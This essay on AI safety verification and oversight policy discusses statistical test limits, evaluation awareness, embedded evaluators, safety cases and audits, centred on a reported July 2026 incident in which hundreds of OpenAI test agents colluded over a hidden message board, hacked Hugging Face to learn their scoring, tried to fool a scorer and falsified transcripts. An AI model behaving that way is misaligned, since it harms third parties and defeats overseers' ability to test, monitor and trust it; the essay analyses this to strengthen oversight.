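Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more worried. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he calls the lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology and hopes that researchers will learn to scan models for dangerous tendencies much as doctors scan brains. If he is right, behavioural tests will miss some tendencies that can be detected only by examining a model's internal workings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group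 of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, partly because some models can tell a test from real use.

London and the safety report could both be right. His argument works only if the trial resembles later use, which is doubtful for the most advanced models, according to the report. A program that reads chest X-rays may meet this condition. An agent, an AI system that uses files and websites to carry out long tasks by itself, is less likely to, because nobody can list the situations it will face. Another weakness in the comparison with drugs is that a regulator can keep a drug off the market until its maker has run trials, but few governments have that power over AI models.

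### A new record for each version

A popular model may carry out millions of tasks a day, so its developer can build up a long record quickly. But the record has to be very long to rule out rare failures. Suppose an agent completes 30,000 test tasks without exceeding what its user authorised. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer can rule out a rate above one breach in 10,000 tasks. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, there could still be 100 breaches a day.

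At a million tasks a day, the developer would need three million tasks without a breach to rule out an average of more than one breach a day. Ruling out more than one a year would take about 1.1 billion tasks, or three years of use. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

An older version's record is still some evidence about a new version, because developers reuse much of their data and many of their methods. But two models from the same company can behave very differently. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally and that was similar in scale to its released model GPT-5.6 Sol. A good record for the released model would have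 been weak evidence about how the research model would behave.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tasks are independent. In July, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds joined the attack. If one agent in 10,000 breaks the rules and 30,000 agents run at once, we would expect about three to break them. But if one of those three can recruit others, the total may be far higher, and testing the agents one at a time would not reveal that risk.

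Public counts of AI failures also usually leave out how many tasks the AI did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents at the major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That would be one incident per million tasks if those agents had completed 44 million tasks, but one per 1,000 if they had completed 44,000.

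Regulators could require developers to publish both numbers for each version and to release new models in stages. If a stage involves no more tasks than the model has already completed without failure, the expected number of failures in that stage is at most three under the 3/*n* rule. Three failures may be acceptable if each one only deletes a file, but not if a single failure could kill people.

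### Tests that a model may recognise

Developers test models on thousands of tasks before release, and outside organisations repeat some of the tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough. A model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit if companies commissioned more of it, but the July breach supports its first two points.

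The effect of the third can be calculated if one makes a simple assumption. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then *n* clean tests provide only (1 − *r*)*n* tests' worth of evidence about what it does the rest of the time, and the upper limit on its failure rate becomes

3 / ((1 − *r*)*n*)

If the model recognises 90% of the tests as tests (*r* = 0.9), the upper limit on its failure rate after 30,000 tests without a failure is one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the results are no evidence of how it behaves in use.

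Nobody knows *r* for current models. Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but the model may recognise a test without writing this down. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often when internal signals linked to recognising tests were suppressed. That supports Amodei's view, since behavioural tests alone had made the model look slightly better than it was.

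The agents in the July breach recognised a test and, unlike an electrical transformer under test, also tried to work out how they would be marked. In their written reasoning, they assumed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers, and many of them worked together on ways to fool it. OpenAI had apparently not set up such a check.

Overseers could require tests built from copies of real tasks, which give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. They could also require tests during training, not just at the end, and tests of many agents working at the same time. Each of these changes would make it stronger evidence when testers found no problems, but overseers still wouldn't know which situations the testers had failed to think of.

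### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators usually saw a model shortly before its release and knew little about how the company had trained it. In September, Amodei said Anthropic would give an outside team lasting access to its offices and systems, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The leading American developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

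Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a six-person team from METR access similar to an employee's, with company computers and office space. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

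Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. METR's position is weaker than this comparison suggests, because a bank can't make its examiners leave, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the others.

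| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's control of them, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
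| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from scores | The work covers a single training run at first |
| Goodfire | Models' internal computations during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because an internal model was the main cause of the July breach. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report which access requests OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see what it could not examine.

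Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

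Employees matter to an inspection because they know where to look. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company disputed their account and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A law could protect employees and let evaluators choose whom to interview.

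### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. OpenAI has proposed writing safety cases for its training runs, before the model is finished, and the July breach is a good reason to start that early.

The four claims that Apollo will examine at OpenAI show what such an argument might look like: training did not reward the model for undermining control, demanding tests do not lead it to try, it has not tried during internal use, and somebody would detect any reasoning about trying.

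The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a model has completed a million tasks and the monitoring has found no attempt to undermine control. If the monitoring would catch every attempt, the rate is probably below three in a million. If it would catch only one in ten, the rate is probably below 30 in a million, and if it would catch none, the clean record is no evidence about the rate. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators took a lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong, unaware that their alarm system had failed. A written argument helps an outsider notice how much the conclusion depends on the monitoring.

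Safety cases can also become box-ticking exercises. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people, although it had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company that has spent heavily on a training run has an even stronger reason to conclude that its model is safe.

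One protection is to have someone else review the argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February, and assesses whether the company gave enough information to support each major claim. Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a survey of how the company's staff use its models. METR had seen some of this evidence and tried to mark where it affected the review. The public therefore has to rely on METR, which relies on what Anthropic chose to show it.

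### Audits and inspection by law

The European Union can inspect AI companies without their consent. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and in serious cases have a model withdrawn from the European market.

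These powers are much closer to a bank examiner's than METR's agreement with Anthropic is. However, the Act mainly concerns models that companies offer in the EU, so it is less clear how far the Commission could inspect a research model that a company in California uses only internally. The powers are also new, and they are useful only if the Commission has enough experts to use them.

Illinois's SB 315 takes a different approach and deals with annual audits. These are too infrequent to check every model, because a developer that releases one every four months will release three between audits. They suit things that change less often, such as whether the monitoring covers all the company's agents and who receives its warnings. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than tests of a single model at release. An annual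 audit could still miss a short lapse like MISO's in 2003 if it happened between audits.

### What outsiders learned about the July breach

OpenAI took a long time to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

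OpenAI has admitted that it could have responded faster to some early signals. It says that one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board in late May, but that on 6 July the managers responsible for handling incidents still didn't know the board existed. FirstEnergy and Optus had similar communication gaps. OpenAI could have closed this gap without a theory of what happens inside a model, so on this point the breach supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect ordinary precautions to prevent most accidents.

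Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's report did not give the number of agents, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

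Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, as early reports had said. If that is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the reason for the attack. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

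The investigation had important limits. It excluded OpenAI's own response, including why the company took 12 days to identify its agents. The three investigators spent six days on site. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some decisions about the text, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would not have this worry, because they would not need an invitation.

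The evidence was hard to use. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI agents to analyse much of the material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. Meters on a power grid can also give wrong readings, but those errors aren't attempts to mislead.

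METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of every serious incident. It says they would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, which could take weeks or months. A copy of the investigators' report was posted on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One commenter there wanted companies to grant the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American air crashes. The commenter thought that if companies refused, a law should require it after severe enough incidents.

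Such a law could start with reporting deadlines like those for American phone companies. It could also require developers to keep an exact copy of any model involved in an incident, so that investigators could rerun it. AI developers change their designs much more often than the makers of the airliners Downer describes, so they would have to check whether each lesson still applied to the next model.

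### Who pays for the damage

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July breach, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*), but no court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

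*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000, a very small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants the court to order better safeguards, which might matter more than the money.

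This attack was easy to connect to OpenAI because the company said publicly on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Other cases will be harder. Suppose a travel agency uses an AI agent that a small software firm built on another company's model, and the agent books 300 customers into a hotel that has closed. The agency, the firm and the model's developer could each blame the others, and nobody may be able to show which instruction or part of the training caused the mistake.

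The largest harms might also cost more than any company could pay. Liability gives a developer too little reason to guard against those harms, because a company that goes bankrupt pays no more if the damage is greater. Lawmakers could require insurance, but insurers set prices from records of past losses, and there are few such records for advanced AI.

Liability can also discourage honesty. A developer that sees OpenAI admit responsibility in July and face a lawsuit in November might conclude that investigating less thoroughly is safer. A legal duty to report incidents would counter this, especially if the penalty for hiding an incident were much larger than the penalty for the incident.

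### Stopping a model in time

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. This is an advantage over a power grid, which nobody can turn off for a week while engineers look for a fault. But the developer first has to notice that something is wrong. By the time OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, the peak of the attack had been over for a week. The speed of an off switch makes no difference if the company takes 12 days to notice a problem.

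Some models can't be switched off, because their developers have published the weights. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own equipment, and the developer can't recall the copies.

Companies therefore also need to limit what an agent can reach while it is running. Overseers could adapt the grid's N-1 criterion by requiring that no single control's failure lets an agent reach the open internet. The rule would be weaker for AI than for a grid, because an agent that is trying to get past its controls may try thousands of combinations, while storms don't target the two power lines whose loss would do the most damage. Two controls might then fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent.

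Customers need fallbacks too. A hospital that uses a model to sort incoming messages could keep a second model from another company in reserve, but different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong on questions from one widely used set. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time.

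Staff who can still do the work themselves are a more independent fallback, as long as they practise. Bainbridge's warning about automation applies here, because the better the model works, the less practice they will get. The hospital could switch the model off one morning a month and have staff sort the messages by hand. This would show whether they can cope and let the hospital compare their decisions with the model's.

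### What a legislator can check

A legislator without technical training can't judge an experiment on a model's internal computations. If two experts disagree about such an experiment, she faces Goldman's problem of how a novice can choose between them. But she can check much of what determines whether experts' conclusions are credible, including who paid them and what they were allowed to see.

| Question | What she could ask for | What it would not show |
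|---|---|---|
| How good is the model's record? | The number of failures and of tasks, for the current version | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Can the evaluators speak freely? | Their contract, and a list of the requests that the company refused | Whether they looked in the right places |
| How quickly does the company notice trouble? | Dated records of past incidents | How it would handle a new kind of incident |
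| Can the company stop a model? | The results of unannounced drills | Whether a real breach would resemble a drill |
| Do the company's experts know what they claim to know? | Predictions written down before a test, with the results | Whether they can predict rarer events |

She could have asked most of these questions about OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and the answer to the third would have been worrying regardless of what the experts thought of the model. Some of the documents are confidential. Legislators could see them in private or have the regulator confirm their contents, but the public would still have to rely on someone else's account of them.

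It is hard to decide who should pay evaluators. METR and Transluce don't accept payment from OpenAI for their assessments, which removes one source of bias, but they still need the company's permission for access. There may also be too few donation-funded evaluators to do the work. A levy on developers, paid to a regulator that chooses the evaluators, would avoid both problems.

### Can auditors understand what developers don't?

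One might object that if a model's own developers can't explain it, outsiders who have had only a few weeks with it have little chance of explaining it. Their approval could even do harm by making people think somebody had understood the model. Greenblatt's experience supports the objection. After six days at OpenAI, he said he and his colleagues lacked good ways of understanding what large groups of agents were doing and why.

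One reply is that many of an auditor's most useful questions are about the people and monitoring around the model rather than the model itself. An auditor can find out whether the monitoring was running, who received its warnings and what they did next. These questions mattered a great deal in July, and a competent outsider could have asked them in May, when a team at OpenAI first saw the message board. Such questions don't help with dangers that come from the model alone and give no warning.

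Auditors also have different incentives from developers. A team that has spent a year training a model may not want to find a flaw that would delay its release. The outside investigators reported how many agents had joined the attack, while OpenAI's report left the number out. This is only modest evidence that outsiders add value, because they worked from data OpenAI gave them and the company may have had the same number.

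The best reply is to test the auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams who didn't know the aim to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Access apparently matters a lot, though four teams is a very small sample. Interpretability may not have made the difference, since the successful teams could also search the training data. The experiment therefore only partly answers Krishnan's question of whether auditors need to look inside a model.

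A regulator could repeat such tests regularly and publish the scores, which a legislator could read without training. She should still read them cautiously. An auditor who finds all ten planted flaws could still be missing up to 26 percent of flaws of the same kind, according to the exact formula behind the 3/*n* rule. Accidental flaws may also be harder to find than planted ones.

Goldman's point about independent experts applies to auditors too. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the few organisations in the field share many methods and probably some blind spots. A regulator could ask one of them to start from different data or to try to prove the others wrong.

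None of these replies covers a danger that nobody knows how to detect. In that case, an auditor can only report that she can't tell whether the model is safe, and her contract should allow her to say so. A regulator could then confine the model to work where people can catch and reverse its mistakes. For example, the regulator might let the model draft a hospital's medication orders but require a pharmacist to approve each one.
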